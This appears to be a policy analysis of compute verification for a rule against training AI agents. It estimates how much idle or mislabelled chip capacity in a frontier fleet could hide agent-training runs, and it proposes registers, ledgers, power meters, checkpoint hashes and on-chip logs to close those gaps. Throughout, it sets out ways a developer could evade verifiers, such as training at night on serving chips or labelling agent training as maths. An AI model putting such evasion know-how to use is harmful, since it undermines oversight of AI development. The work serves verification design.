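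The leases don't prove that the chips were idle before. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX, which had acquired xAI in February, ran into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centers. Bug's *SpaceX iznajmio Anthropicu cijeli Colossus 1*, a Croatian account of the same report, says Colossus 1 contains several generations of Nvidia chips. In a job that spans all the sites, the faster chips have to wait for the slower ones.

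Other explanations are compatible with this one. Tom's Hardware cites reports that Colossus 1 may have had more capacity than users of xAI's model Grok needed. In *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, Alderson (2026) suggests that SpaceX's upcoming stock-market listing, a real shortage of compute and xAI's skill at building data centers all played a part.

Anthropic's price works out to about $5.30 per chip-hour. At that rate, a developer that tied up 3,750 chips it did not need for 90 days would forgo about $43 million in rent. A verifier could reasonably ask why the developer tolerated the waste, though xAI's case suggests that the cause may be an engineering problem the developer has not yet solved.

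Leases also make chips harder to count. If SpaceX left the 325,000 GPUs out of its declaration because Anthropic used them, and Anthropic left them out because SpaceX owned them, 2.8 billion chip-hours a year would be missing from both declarations. The verifier has to assign every leased chip to one declaration.

### Three ways to account for slow chips

There is no simple way to measure how many operations a chip performs. Baker and colleagues note that utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. They describe three methods of compute accounting that use external sensors. In each, the verifier first has to confirm the declared operations separately, for example by rerunning random parts of the job. As part of this check, the verifier also has to detect duplicated work, such as repeated tests.

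The simplest method assumes that the developer ran its declared jobs efficiently. The verifier measures how many hours the chips were active, perhaps with a meter on the power supply to each server, and compares the total with the hours the job should have taken:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (rated operations per hour × assumed MFU)

The 10,000-chip job takes 21.6 million chip-hours over 90 days. If the verifier assumes an MFU of 40%, the declared operations account for 13.5 million, leaving 8.1 million unexplained. This method can miss undeclared work if the developer achieves a higher MFU than the verifier assumes. At 45%, the declared operations would need only 12 million chip-hours, so 1.5 million of the hours the verifier accepted could have gone to other work.

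The verifier can set the assumption by looking at similar jobs on similar clusters or by building a theoretical model of the job, but Baker and colleagues expect significant error either way. The verifier may also need to check the chip's rated speed, since the chip maker could collude with the developer to understate it. To check, the verifier could compare the chip with known ones or physically examine its circuits.

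A second method estimates operations instead of counting hours. The verifier measures the chips' power draw over time and multiplies the energy used by the estimated operations per unit of energy. This should be fairer to a slow but honest developer, because chips that wait for data perform fewer operations. However, the total includes repeated operations, so the verifier has to limit how much repetition it accepts.

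The cap can be too high or too low. Repeating the whole forward pass adds a third to a training job's operations. If the verifier allows for this repetition but the developer avoids it, the developer could use a quarter of the permitted operations for another job. If the verifier doesn't allow for it, an honest developer that repeats the forward pass can't account for a quarter of its operations.

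Converting energy to operations is also difficult because the result depends on the number format, memory traffic, temperature and clock speed, and power rises faster than clock speed. Meta saw the throughput of its Llama 3 run vary by 1% to 2% as the temperature changed during the day. A few ordinary meters can measure the power of a whole data center, but the verifier must then subtract what cooling and networking use. Measuring each chip precisely may require changes to the servers.

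One power reading can also fit several kinds of work. Baker and colleagues give an example with two servers. For the same reading, the first could have done 100 operations of job A or 200 of job B, and the second 200 of A or 100 of B. A developer could declare 100 operations of A on the first server and 100 of B on the second. If it had actually run B on the first and A on the second, it would have done 400 operations but declared only 200. They propose rejecting any declared arrangement that is clearly less efficient than another arrangement of the same jobs.

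The third method uses each job's physical signature, such as the pattern of its power draw or data traffic over time. Checkpoints are one possible part of that signature, since Uptime Institute notes that power demand drops across all the servers while the job prepares one. The verifier counts the active chip-hours and accepts those whose readings match a declared job it has already checked. It can get the expected signature by running the job on similar chips under its own physical control, or the developer can derive the signature from a model of the job.

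An honest but slow job should pass this test if the verifier runs the same slow code. But the method assumes that the verifier can tell from a signature how many chip-hours the job needed. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might condense a job into fewer chip-hours while preserving its signature. The test chips could also contain a hidden flaw that changes their behaviour. The signature must also be specific, because one that only identified training would match both permitted training and barred agent training.

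The methods can reinforce one another. For example, if a developer changes its software to exceed the MFU that the verifier assumed, the change may alter the job's signature. But the first two methods conflict when applied strictly to training, because the first assumes the highest possible MFU, which developers often reach by repeating operations, and the second assumes no repetition. A verifier can use both methods on jobs that run a finished model, which normally involve no repetition.

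None of this is ready for use. Baker and colleagues list suitable sensors and better models of utilisation and power as open research problems. They write that external devices, even at their best, suit rules that tolerate a small undeclared fraction of compute. That fraction becomes more dangerous over time, as developers learn to train capable models with less compute.

### Generous and strict assumptions

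With the first method, a verifier who assumes low efficiency leaves room for hidden work, while one who assumes high efficiency casts suspicion on honest developers with slow software. The table applies three efficiency assumptions to the same 21.6-million-hour job, declared at 25%. The third column shows the results if the developer told the truth, and the fourth shows them if it actually reached 40%.

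| Assumed MFU | Hours accepted (millions) | Honest hours left unexplained (millions) | Hours that could be hidden (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 21.6 | 0 | 8.1 |
| 30% | 18.0 | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| 40% | 13.5 | 8.1 | 0 |

The last two columns add up to 8.1 million in every row, so changing the assumption within this range only moves the error from one kind of developer to the other. To reduce the total, the verifier needs better evidence of how efficiently this job can run.

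Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier use the best MFU achievable in practice, rather than a large overestimate. They also suggest technical help for developers that fall short of it. Developers might pay for this help, since using their chips better would save them money. For the second method, the rules could limit how many operations a developer may repeat, because banning repetition altogether would make training substantially less efficient.

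Some developers have good reason to accept low efficiency. For example, a service that must answer quickly may process fewer requests at once, so each chip performs fewer operations. Baker and colleagues hope the verifier could recognise such cases from other measurements or ask users to confirm the response times.

Technical help has a political drawback, because it transfers technology, possibly to a rival state. Baker and colleagues reply that the possible gains are limited, since developers commonly reach around 50% utilization in training and can never exceed 100%. This is reasonable for a developer at 40% or 50%. But raising a developer from 11% to 40% would multiply its useful training compute by 3.6, and competitors would be unlikely to consider that a minor side effect of verification. Software advice would also do little to fix mismatched chips or slow links between data centers.

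The benchmark is uncertain. Baker and colleagues call 50% common, but The Information's source said most of xAI's competitors struggle to exceed 40%. The figures may refer to different jobs or ratings. A verifier who assumed 50% for an honest developer running at 40% would leave a fifth of its chip-hours unexplained. The assumption would also need frequent revision if developers can improve as quickly as Nicolls hoped.

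### Efficiency slack in the reference fleet

The 500,000 chips that the reference fleet uses for training and research supply 4,380 million chip-hours a year. The low case assumes that the verifier knows every job's efficiency to within the margin of error that *Thomson* reports for continued pre-training, and that the true efficiency is at the top of that margin. In the high case, the verifier accepts a developer's claim of 11% efficiency when the true figure is 40%. The middle case is the worked example.

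| Case | Declared and actual utilisation | Million chip-hours freed a year |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 85.0% and 86.2% | 61 (0.7% of the fleet) |
| Middle | 25% and 40% | 1,643 (19%) |
| High | 11% and 40% | 3,176 (36%) |

The high case would be hard to sustain, because a developer that claimed 11% for every job would stand out from its competitors. Claiming 25% would attract less attention, especially for reinforcement learning, and would still free enough chip-hours for about 150 projects that each use 5,000 H100s for 90 days.

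## How much agent training the slack could absorb

A developer wouldn't have to rely on one kind of slack. It could train an agent partly on spare chips, partly on chips that serve fewer users at night, and partly on chips that a declared job holds but doesn't need. The chip-hours available for this are:

**usable chip-hours = sum of (slack share × fleet chip-hours × usable fraction)**

The slack share is the fraction of the fleet's yearly chip-hours that falls into a given kind of slack. The usable fraction is the fraction of that slack the developer could use to train an agent while still doing its other necessary work. For a chip without electricity, the usable fraction is zero.

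The shares below are the low and high estimates for the reference fleet. "Hours" means millions of usable chip-hours a year.

| Kind of slack | Low share | Usable | Hours | High share | Usable | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare, under repair or not yet switched on | 0.6% | 65% | 33 | 33% | 21% | 620 |
| Held for demand peaks and paused runs | 1.4% | 90% | 113 | 21% | 90% | 1,666 |
| Failed, cancelled and repeated runs | 0.8% | 0% | 0 | 38% | 10% | 331 |
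| Research without a recorded purpose | 2.3% | 10% | 20 | 45% | 10% | 396 |
| Low efficiency | 0.7% | 50% | 31 | 36% | 50% | 1,588 |
| Sum | 5.9% | | 197 | 174% | | 4,601 |

None of the usable fractions is a measurement. The two for spare chips follow from the earlier estimates of which chips work and have power. The others are assumptions:

- Chips held for demand peaks have power and a network connection, so nearly all their free hours count. The missing 10% allows for interrupted work and time spent switching between jobs.
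- In the low case for failed runs, the developer has declared its cancelled runs and the crashes were real, so nothing is left to use. The high case allows 10%, because most failed and cancelled jobs are research that the developer needs.
- Research without a recorded purpose gets 10% for the same reason.
- For low efficiency, 50% assumes that half of the apparent inefficiency is real.

The slack shares combine measurements from particular clusters with assumptions about a frontier developer:

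| Kind of slack | Measured or reported | Estimated or assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Spare, under repair or not yet switched on | Failure rates at Meta | Repair times; share of chips awaiting power |
| Held for demand peaks and paused runs | DeepSeek's load on one day; OpenAI's reallocation in one week | Half the fleet serves users; number of sites; size of the paused run |
| Failed, cancelled and repeated runs | Shares at SAKURAONE and Acme; Llama 3's crash rate | A frontier developer's jobs fail at similar rates |
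| Research without a recorded purpose | None | Spending on final runs; a 6% audit error |
| Low efficiency | *Thomson*'s margin of error; xAI's reported 11% | The efficiency that the same jobs could have reached |

The high-case shares add up to 174% of the fleet because they count some chips more than once. In the high case, 31% of the chips have not entered service, so they can't also be serving users or running jobs. The estimates for failed runs, unexplained research and low efficiency all draw on the same 500,000 chips.

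A rough correction reduces every kind of slack except spares by 31% and counts only the low-efficiency hours from those 500,000 chips. This gives 620 + 0.69 × (1,666 + 1,588), or about 2,900 million chip-hours, which is a third of the fleet's annual supply. The overlap in the low case is small enough to ignore.

A developer could reach the high total only if the verifier accepted poor explanations for nearly everything. The comparisons below therefore use the low total of 197 million, which is 2.2% of the fleet's supply. The total could be lower still, for example 96 million if the developer could use only 10% of the hours held for demand peaks and paused runs.

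### What an agent-training run takes

Few developers publish the size of their reinforcement-learning runs. DeepSeek is an exception. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company used 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train an experimental version of its R1 reasoning model, and for about 80 hours to train R1 itself. Creating training data took another 5,000 chip-hours. The total was 147,000, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. (The paper also describes the 80 hours as "about 4 days", which would add roughly 8,000 chip-hours.)

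R1 is only a stand-in for an agent. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the peer-reviewed account, acknowledges that the model could not use tools such as search engines. DeepSeek had also done little large-scale reinforcement learning on software engineering, because evaluating each attempt took too long. The test scores are consistent with this. Between the earlier V3 model and R1, scores rose from 39.2% to 79.8% on a mathematics competition, but only from 42.0% to 49.2% on a set of real software problems.

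*MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes a run closer to agent training. The run trained the model on real software problems in sandboxes (isolated environments for running code), as well as on mathematics and other tasks. It used 512 H800s for three weeks, or about 258,000 chip-hours. The reported rental cost of $534,700 works out to $2.07 per chip-hour, so the published figures are consistent.

Much smaller runs are possible. In *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026), training an 8-billion-parameter agent took four H200s about 72 hours. An entire study can also be small. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports about 61,000 H100-hours in total, including around 32,000 for a set of 324 runs, an average of 99 per run.

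*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) is the largest published study in this area. It used more than 400,000 GB200-hours, including 100,000 for a single run. That is about a million H100-hours in total, at 2.53 H100s to a GB200. The study covered reasoning about mathematics and code, so it too is a stand-in for agent training.

No comparable figures are available for a frontier developer's agent training in 2026, so the size of the frontier-scale run below, 10,000 H100-equivalents for three months, is an assumption. It may be too small, because Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute between two successive OpenAI reasoning models, o1 and o3, and OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips. The last row therefore shows a run ten times larger.

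| Run | H100-hours | Share of the fleet's year | Number that fit in 197 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with 8 billion parameters | 288 | 0.000003% | 684,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 147,000 | 0.0017% | 1,340 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 258,000 | 0.0029% | 760 |
| Khatri and colleagues' whole study | 1.0 million | 0.012% | 195 |
| Frontier-scale: 10,000 chips, three months | 21.9 million | 0.25% | 9 |
| 100,000 chips, three months | 219 million | 2.5% | 0.9 |

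Even 1% of the reference fleet supplies 87.6 million chip-hours over a year. At an MFU of 40%, using the H100's 16-bit rating, that is about 1.25 × 10²⁶ operations, over three times the 3.8 × 10²⁵ needed to pre-train Llama 3.1 405B. (Using the 8-bit rating would double the operation count.) Comparing chip-hours gives a similar result. In *DeepSeek v3*, the software developer Willison cites 30.84 million GPU-hours for the Llama model, so 1% of the fleet could support 2.8 such runs in a year.

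A developer would get fewer operations from the same chips if it trained agents on them. *EngGPT2* (2026), another developer's technical report, gives an MFU consistently well below 10% for post-training, partly because generating text uses chips inefficiently. At 10% MFU, 1% of the fleet would perform about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations a year. The table of runs already accounts for this inefficiency, because published chip-hours reflect how slowly the chips ran.

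### Six premises

The argument that a developer could hide agent training depends on six premises, not just the arithmetic, and it fails if any of them is false. A "small" run here is the size of DeepSeek-R1's or MiniMax-M1's, and a "large" run uses 10,000 chips for three months. Both take place in the reference fleet.

| Premise | Small run | Large run |
|---|---|---|
| Enough chip-hours exist | Holds | Holds, unless the developer must also hide many experiments |
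| The chips are free at the same time | Holds | Holds, if the run can stop each morning |
| The chips have power and suitable networking | Holds | Holds at sites with thousands of free chips |
| A base model and training environments are at hand | Holds | Probably holds |
| Few people need to know | Holds | Doubtful |
| No other trace appears | Mostly holds | Fails if a verifier has independent measurements |

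### Enough chip-hours

Published run sizes, including those in the ledger in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, leave out much of the work behind a model. DeepSeek's 147,000 hours, for example, don't include its preparatory work on a smaller model. Final training runs made up only 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. If a hidden project had the same proportions, a final run of 21.9 million chip-hours would need another 206 million for other R&D. The total of 228 million is more than the low estimate of usable slack.

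A developer might not have to hide those experiments, however. If a rule barred only agents, the developer could test its training methods openly on mathematics problems. Khatri and colleagues' results show how useful such tests can be. They modelled the success rate as an S-shaped function of compute:

share of possible improvement = 1 ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)ᴮ)

C is the compute used, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible improvement, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training for a model with 8 billion parameters closely predicted the results up to 100,000 GPU-hours. But a method that works on mathematics may not work as well for agents.

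The same formula implies that a verifier gains only a limited amount by shrinking the slack. Suppose B is 1 and a developer planned to use four times M, which would give 80% of the possible improvement. If the verifier forced the developer to use half as much compute, the developer would still get 67%.

The premise is much more likely to hold for small runs, because the R1 project would use less than 1% of the low total even at ten times its published size.

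### Chips free at the same time

A run can be short of chips at a given hour even if the yearly total is large enough. Spread evenly over the year, 197 million chip-hours would amount to about 22,500 chips. But more than half of those hours come from demand peaks and paused runs, and most of these are available only at night. The remaining slack averages about 9,600 chips around the clock, slightly too few for the large run.

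The developer could train at night instead. If the quiet period lasts eight hours, the low case leaves about 41,000 serving chips free each night, even after the developer uses 85% of the free hours for declared work. At a usable fraction of 90%, the large run would need about 73 such nights.

Agent training suits these gaps because most of the work is generating rollouts. In a test in *PEARL* (2026), rollouts took 81.8% of the total time despite having four times as many chips as model updates. *ROSE* (2026) presents a system for running agent-training rollouts on chips that serve users.

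The developer also doesn't need separate groups of chips for rollouts and updates. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) describes a method in which the same chips alternate between the two without waiting for the slowest attempt. The method was about twice as fast as conventional training that waits. A nightly run would take longer and need more management than a continuous one, but would still be feasible.

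### Power and networking

The chips that update the model need fast connections to each other, while the chips that generate rollouts can be far away. In *INTELLECT-2* (2025), rollouts ran on scattered machines that the developer did not have to trust, and only the updates ran on central ones. The two groups exchanged only data and checkpoints. Rollouts can also run on older chips. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends against H100s for generating text, because memory limits the speed and the older A100 produces about as many tokens per dollar.

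The central group of chips can be small. *Miles v0.1* (2026) reports a run that used 64 GB300s to train GLM-5.2, a model with 744 billion parameters, to do coding tasks in a computer terminal. Half the chips handled rollouts and half handled updates. Each updating chip had to handle about 279 gigabytes of the values used to adjust the model, more than its memory could hold, so the software streamed them to a local disk. A developer using H100s, which have much less memory, would need more chips.

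Some kinds of slack are too scattered for training updates, which need fast connections between chips. In the low case, each group of 16,384 chips has only 12 spare servers, or 96 chips, so a run on 512 chips would need the spares from six groups. In the large run, between a fifth and a half of the chips would perform updates if the developer used the proportions in *PEARL* or *Miles v0.1*. Those 2,000 to 5,000 chips would probably need to be at one site.

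Serving chips could supply them if the fleet has only a few sites. If the 41,000 chips free at night were spread over five sites, each would have about 8,000. With 50 small sites, the large run would have to wait for a paused run to free a suitable group of chips. DeepSeek's serving chips were connected well enough for training, since the company gave its servers to research and training at night, but other developers' chips may not be.

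### A base model and training environments

The developer's lawful base model takes most of the compute. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* puts pre-training for R1's base model at 2.66 million H800-hours on 2,048 chips, 18 times what DeepSeek then used to turn it into R1. MiniMax also trained its existing model on another 7.5 trillion tokens before starting reinforcement learning. With 45.9 billion parameters active per token, that took about 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations, or roughly 725,000 H100-hours at 40% of the chip's rated 8-bit speed.

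Environments are a more serious obstacle. An agent needs many tasks, software to attempt them in, and a reliable way to score the results. DeepSeek's difficulties with software engineering show that slow scoring can delay a project even when chips are available. But DeepSeek also wrote that an environment for tool use would not be hard to build, and MiniMax built its sandboxes from an existing set of software problems.

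Developers can now also generate environments with AI. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* reports that this took about 3,500 H100-hours and $2,800 in fees for other companies' models. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), a technical report on another model, describes a hub for sharing environments and a system of sandboxes for running code. A frontier developer may also already have suitable environments, either left over from before the rule or in use for testing permitted models.

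A large run would need a wider range of harder tasks, or the model would stop learning. None of these sources shows how many tasks a frontier agent needs, so this premise is less certain for the large run.

### How many people need to know

Khatri and colleagues' paper has nine authors, so a small team can do research that uses a million H100-hours. A small hidden run might need fewer people if AI agents wrote the code and monitored the jobs.

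Author lists omit the staff who keep the chips running, and hidden training would need some of them to cooperate. Someone would have to record working chips as broken or leave a night-time job out of the declaration. Using several kinds of slack would require more teams to cooperate, because different teams usually handle repairs, user demand and research jobs. A small run could use one kind of slack and involve one team. In the low case, the large run could avoid involving several teams only by relying on the chips held for demand peaks, and the operators of those chips would see thousands of them busy every night.

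At $2 a chip-hour, the large run would use $43.8 million of compute, but the developer has already paid for the slack, so the finance department would see no new invoice to question.

Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs relatively simple and ready to implement, but say their effectiveness depends on the number and loyalty of the people involved. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, also discusses whistleblower protection as a way to verify training compute. Such a program would be more likely to expose a large run than a small one, because more people could report it. It would work less well if the staff saw only an approved project.

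The project is worthwhile only if the developer also uses the agent. Selling it to customers would expose it, but a few researchers could use it internally for longer without attracting attention.

### Other traces

Hidden training leaves evidence outside the chip-hour records, such as electricity use. Epoch AI estimates that one H100 needs about 1.45 kilowatts of power capacity, including its share of the server and other computing equipment. At full power, the small run's 512 H100s would draw 0.7 megawatts, or 0.05% of the reference fleet's draw, and the large run would draw 14.5 megawatts, or 1%. The small run would probably be undetectable on a meter for the whole fleet, and even the large one could look like normal variation. Meters on individual servers would show which supposedly idle chips were working.

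Agent training also leaves a trace in network traffic. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a model the size of GLM-5.2 fill about 1.5 terabytes. Every copy that generates rollouts needs new weights periodically, so a run with 100 copies would move about 150 terabytes at each full update. Agent training also uses CPUs to run the environments and score the results. *Internalizing Curriculum Judgment for LLM Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that this CPU work dominates the scoring of code and agent tasks.

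Permitted reinforcement learning produces similar traffic on similar processors, so a verifier would have to match each trace to a declared job. Baker and colleagues identify six largely independent sources of evidence: chip security features, devices that intercept network traffic, physical sensors, whistleblowers, staff interviews, and national intelligence. The large run meets their definition of large-scale use, but a run on 512 chips for three weeks does not.

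Many of the technologies a verifier would need don't exist yet or haven't been seriously tested, so a developer today might be able to hide even a large training run from outside inspectors, though not necessarily from its own staff. If a verifier had reliable sensors and could compare their readings with the developer's declarations, the developer could no longer hide the large run. A small run would still have a good chance of going unnoticed among hundreds of thousands of chips doing permitted work.

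### The same sum for 10,000 chips

A fleet of 10,000 H100-equivalents supplies 87.6 million chip-hours a year. With the same low shares and usable fractions, 1.97 million of those chip-hours could go to agent training.

| Run | Share of the small fleet's year | Number that fit in 1.97 million |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.17% | 13 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 0.29% | 7 |
| Khatri and colleagues' whole study | 1.2% | 1 |
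| Frontier-scale: 10,000 chips, three months | 25% | 0 |

The frontier-scale run would occupy the entire fleet for three months, so nobody could mistake it for slack. Even with the high estimates, the small fleet would have only about 3,300 usable chips on average, and the run would take about nine months on them.

A run the size of DeepSeek-R1 still fits, but it would be much easier to notice. The low total averages 225 chips, so the run would take about 27 days instead of 12. Using 512 chips at once would take up 5% of the fleet, which a power meter for the whole site could detect and most of the operations team would probably notice. The shares may also differ, since small clusters tend to keep proportionally more spares and a small developer may serve few users.

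Larger fleets make the problem worse. If the reference fleet grew fourfold, as forecasts imply for OpenAI and Anthropic during 2026, the frontier-scale run would fall from 0.25% to 0.06% of the fleet's annual compute supply.

A rule that requires every developer to account for 99% of its chip-hours would therefore be much stricter for small developers. The operator of the 10,000-chip fleet could leave 876,000 chip-hours unexplained, which is 4% of what a frontier-scale run needs. The operator of the reference fleet could leave 87.6 million unexplained, enough for four such runs. A verifier should set the allowance in chip-hours and keep it below the size of the smallest run the rule has to prevent.

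## Records that would shrink the slack

A developer can hide training in slack only if outsiders can't establish what its chips were doing, or if it can choose the explanation afterwards. Eight kinds of record would make both conditions harder to meet. Large operators probably already keep parts of most of these records for maintenance, billing and planning, but rarely in a form that outsiders could check.

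| Record | Who has it now | Slack it narrows most |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | The operator's inventory; the supplier's sales records | Spare, under repair or not yet switched on |
| Repair and return papers | The operator and the supplier | Under repair |
| Seals on idle chips | They would be new | Paused runs; chips with no use for weeks |
| Power readings per server | The operator's monitoring system | Any chips the developer calls idle |
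| Job ledger | The scheduler, without purpose or outputs | Failed, cancelled and repeated runs |
| Hashes of checkpoints and code | The developer, for some of its software | Cancelled runs, research and low efficiency |
| Research budgets | Managers, as quotas | Research without a recorded purpose |
| Reserve policy | Capacity planners | Capacity held for demand peaks |

### Chip register, repair papers and seals

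A chip register lists every chip by serial number, with its location and state over time. The states might be boxed, installed without power, under test, in service, on standby, under repair, returned, or sealed. Each chip must be in exactly one state at any moment, so the hours in all the states must add up to the fleet's installed chip-hours. Each change of state also needs a time and a cause, such as a repair ticket.

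The register would help most with new chips. In the high estimate for the reference fleet, chips that have power but are still under test supply about 418 million chip-hours a year. If the register recorded when each test started and ended, the verifier could pick out the chips that spent much longer under test than others of the same type.

A developer could falsify the register by leaving chips out or listing working chips as broken. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes tracking chips from the few companies that make them, so that an omitted chip would still appear in someone else's records. Manufacturers often burn the serial number into the chip, and an inspector can read it digitally and physically. The inspector can therefore choose a line in the register and ask to see that chip.

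Repair records list the fault, the tests performed, the dates, and the serial number of any replacement. If the chip went back to the supplier, the supplier has a matching receipt, so a false entry would require the supplier's help. But many repairs happen on site. At the Llama 3 failure rate, about 525 of the reference fleet's servers would fail every day, and most would probably return to service after a restart or a local repair. For those, the verifier would have to compare the repair ticket with the fault log and the server's power use. A chip that is repeatedly under repair but never goes back to the supplier would warrant further checks.

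If the developer won't need some chips for weeks, it can switch off their power and let the verifier seal the connection. The verifier then no longer has to judge whether those chips are idle. Sealing works for paused runs, which account for up to 120 million chip-hours a year in the reference fleet, but not for a surge reserve, which the developer may need within minutes.

Someone could still break a seal and replace it. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Cankaya treats seals and cameras as helpful but expects physical monitoring to remain necessary for the foreseeable future.

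### Power readings and the job ledger

Power readings for each server would quickly disprove a false claim that chips were idle, even for a run too small to show in the fleet's total power use, but they couldn't distinguish permitted training from agent training.

A developer that controls the monitoring software could alter the readings. The verifier could install its own meters, or check that the readings for servers, cooling and network equipment add up to the electricity the site draws from the grid. Comparing totals is a weak check, however, because even the frontier-scale run would add only 1% to the reference fleet's draw.

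The job ledger fills gaps in the power readings by listing each job's owner, purpose, chips, start and end times, reason for ending and outputs. Schedulers already record most of this, but their entries for why a job ended are too crude. The ledger should replace "cancelled" with a more specific reason, such as "stopped because scores no longer improved" or "stopped to free chips for another team". Each entry should also identify the checkpoint the job started from, so that the verifier can link the parts of a long run.

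A ledger of the training each cancelled job completed would move up to 2,628 million chip-hours a year from slack to declared use. The developer would find it hard to falsify the chips and times, which have to match the register and the power readings, but could much more easily misstate a job's purpose.

### Hashes of checkpoints and code

A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. Changing the file changes the hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the file. A developer can therefore give a verifier the hash of a secret checkpoint without revealing the model.

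The hash is useful because the developer sends it when the job saves the checkpoint, before either side knows which jobs an inspector will choose. If the inspector later asks for that checkpoint, the developer can't substitute one from a harmless job, because the hash would not match. The same applies to the code, the training data and the settings.

Hashes of checkpoints and code reduce several kinds of slack. An inspector can check what a cancelled run had trained, or run the committed code to see how efficiently it uses the chips. A hash takes almost no storage, but it is useless if the developer has deleted the file it was made from. A retention rule could require developers to keep the last checkpoint of every large run and a few earlier ones, since keeping every hourly save would be impractical.

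A developer could also commit false files or omit a checkpoint. Hashes computed on the developer's own machines show only that a file has not changed since it was hashed.

### Research budgets and a reserve policy

A research budget would record how many chip-hours a team received, who is responsible for them, and what they are for. The description of their purpose can be short, but it has to cover whatever the rule restricts. Under a rule against agent training, for example, the person responsible would state whether any job trains a model to act over many steps with tools. The verifier can then check that the chip-hours of the jobs charged to the budget add up to the total used.

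A named owner gives the inspector someone to interview and makes a false label a personal risk. The label could still be false, or the owner might not know what an AI agent launched in their name. In the reference fleet, between 203 million and 3,960 million chip-hours a year lack a recorded purpose, depending on how much the developer itemises.

A reserve policy states in advance how many chips the developer will hold for failures, demand surges and the loss of a site, and how it calculated each number. Surge and site-loss reserves come to 1,132 million chip-hours in the high estimate. Without such a policy, a developer that couldn't account for some chip-hours could choose a reserve size afterward that would explain them. The developer could still write a policy with overly large reserves, but the verifier would see it before the period began and could object.

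The policy should also say whether other jobs may use the reserve until it is needed. If so, the ledger should record the hours those jobs use. Otherwise, the power readings should show that the servers are idle.

### One cancelled job in all the records

Suppose a research team plans to train a model on maths problems for 30 days, using 2,000 H100s in 250 servers. The owner stops the job after 18 days because the scores have stopped improving. By then it has used 864,000 chip-hours, more than three times as many as MiniMax-M1's reinforcement-learning run.

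At published failure rates, such a job would stop between 10 and 19 times in 18 days. Suppose it stops 14 times, 11 of them because a server fails. The job saves a checkpoint every hour and takes five minutes to restart. Three of the failed servers need a part from the supplier.

| Record | Entry | What it must agree with |
|---|---|---|
| Research budget | 1.5 million chip-hours for maths reasoning; 864,000 spent | The sum of the jobs charged to it |
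| Job ledger | 15 linked entries over 18 days; the last one stopped for lack of progress | Power readings, test scores and the budget |
| Chip register | 250 servers in service at a time; 11 failed servers replaced from standby | The ledger's list of servers |
| Repair papers | 11 faults; three parts sent to the supplier | The supplier's receipts and the times of the interruptions |
| Power readings | Heavy load for 18 days, with 14 interruptions | The ledger's start and end times |
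| Hashes | About 430 checkpoints, plus the code and data | The checkpoint that each restart loaded |
| Reserve policy | A standby pool large enough for the 11 replacements | The number of standby servers in the register |
| Seals | 500 chips sealed from day 18 to day 30 | No power use by those chips |

The chip-hours also have to add up. Stopping early freed 576,000 of the planned 1.44 million. In this example, the developer moves 1,500 chips to other jobs and seals the remaining 500.

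| Use of the planned chip-hours | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Training completed | 847,700 |
| Repeated work and restarts | 16,300 |
| Other declared jobs after day 18 | 432,000 |
| Sealed chips | 144,000 |
| Total | 1,440,000 |

A developer that secretly continued the run after day 18 would have to explain why the servers were still drawing power. If it claimed the job had crashed on day two, the power readings, repair records and restarts would contradict that.

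But if the team had trained an agent instead and called it maths, nearly every entry would be the same, and the budget, register, repair papers and power readings would still agree. The inspector would have to examine the committed code, data and checkpoints to find the difference. The inspector could pick two successive checkpoints and repeat the hour of training between them, which would take 2,000 chip-hours, or 0.23% of the job.

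The repeated hour might not match exactly, because training isn't perfectly reproducible. And if the developer had committed files from a different job, the repeat would succeed without revealing what the 2,000 chips had done. The verifier therefore also needs evidence from the chips or the network.

### Logs made on the chip

Much of this work started with Shavit's proposal. At random moments, a chip's firmware, the low-level software built into it, would briefly interrupt the chip and copy the part of the model's weights in the chip's memory. The firmware would hash this copy and either store the hash on the chip or sign it and send it to a server the verifier trusts. The moments have to be random because a developer that knew the schedule could load false weights just before each snapshot.

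The developer would keep a training transcript for every model, with its data, settings and intermediate checkpoints. If a verifier found a hash of model weights on a chip, the developer would have to produce the transcript of the training that led to those weights. Repeating the whole run would use as much compute as the original, so Shavit suggests protocols that test a transcript without a full rerun.

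Shavit's calculations use an average of one snapshot per chip every ten days. At that rate, the cancelled job would leave about 3,600 snapshots, and about 83% of its chips would hold at least one, so an inspector would need to examine only a sample of the chips. A genuine transcript would also show what share of the training steps used reinforcement learning, which is close to the information needed to enforce a rule on agents.

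Someone with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's security features, but Shavit argues that most such attacks damage the chip in ways an inspector could find. The inspector would check the serial number, read the logs and look for tampering, either at the data center or at a neutral site.

Two gaps could leave slack. Chips sold without the necessary security features may be impossible to upgrade. Shavit also expects that some chips would have to be exempt, because the firmware can't reliably distinguish training from other heavy computing and small research projects couldn't bear the overhead. Exempting even 1% of the reference fleet would leave room for four frontier-scale runs a year. Shavit suggests limiting the connections between exempt chips to prevent large-scale training, but that would do little to limit the rollouts in agent training, which run on separate machines.

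### Recording the network traffic

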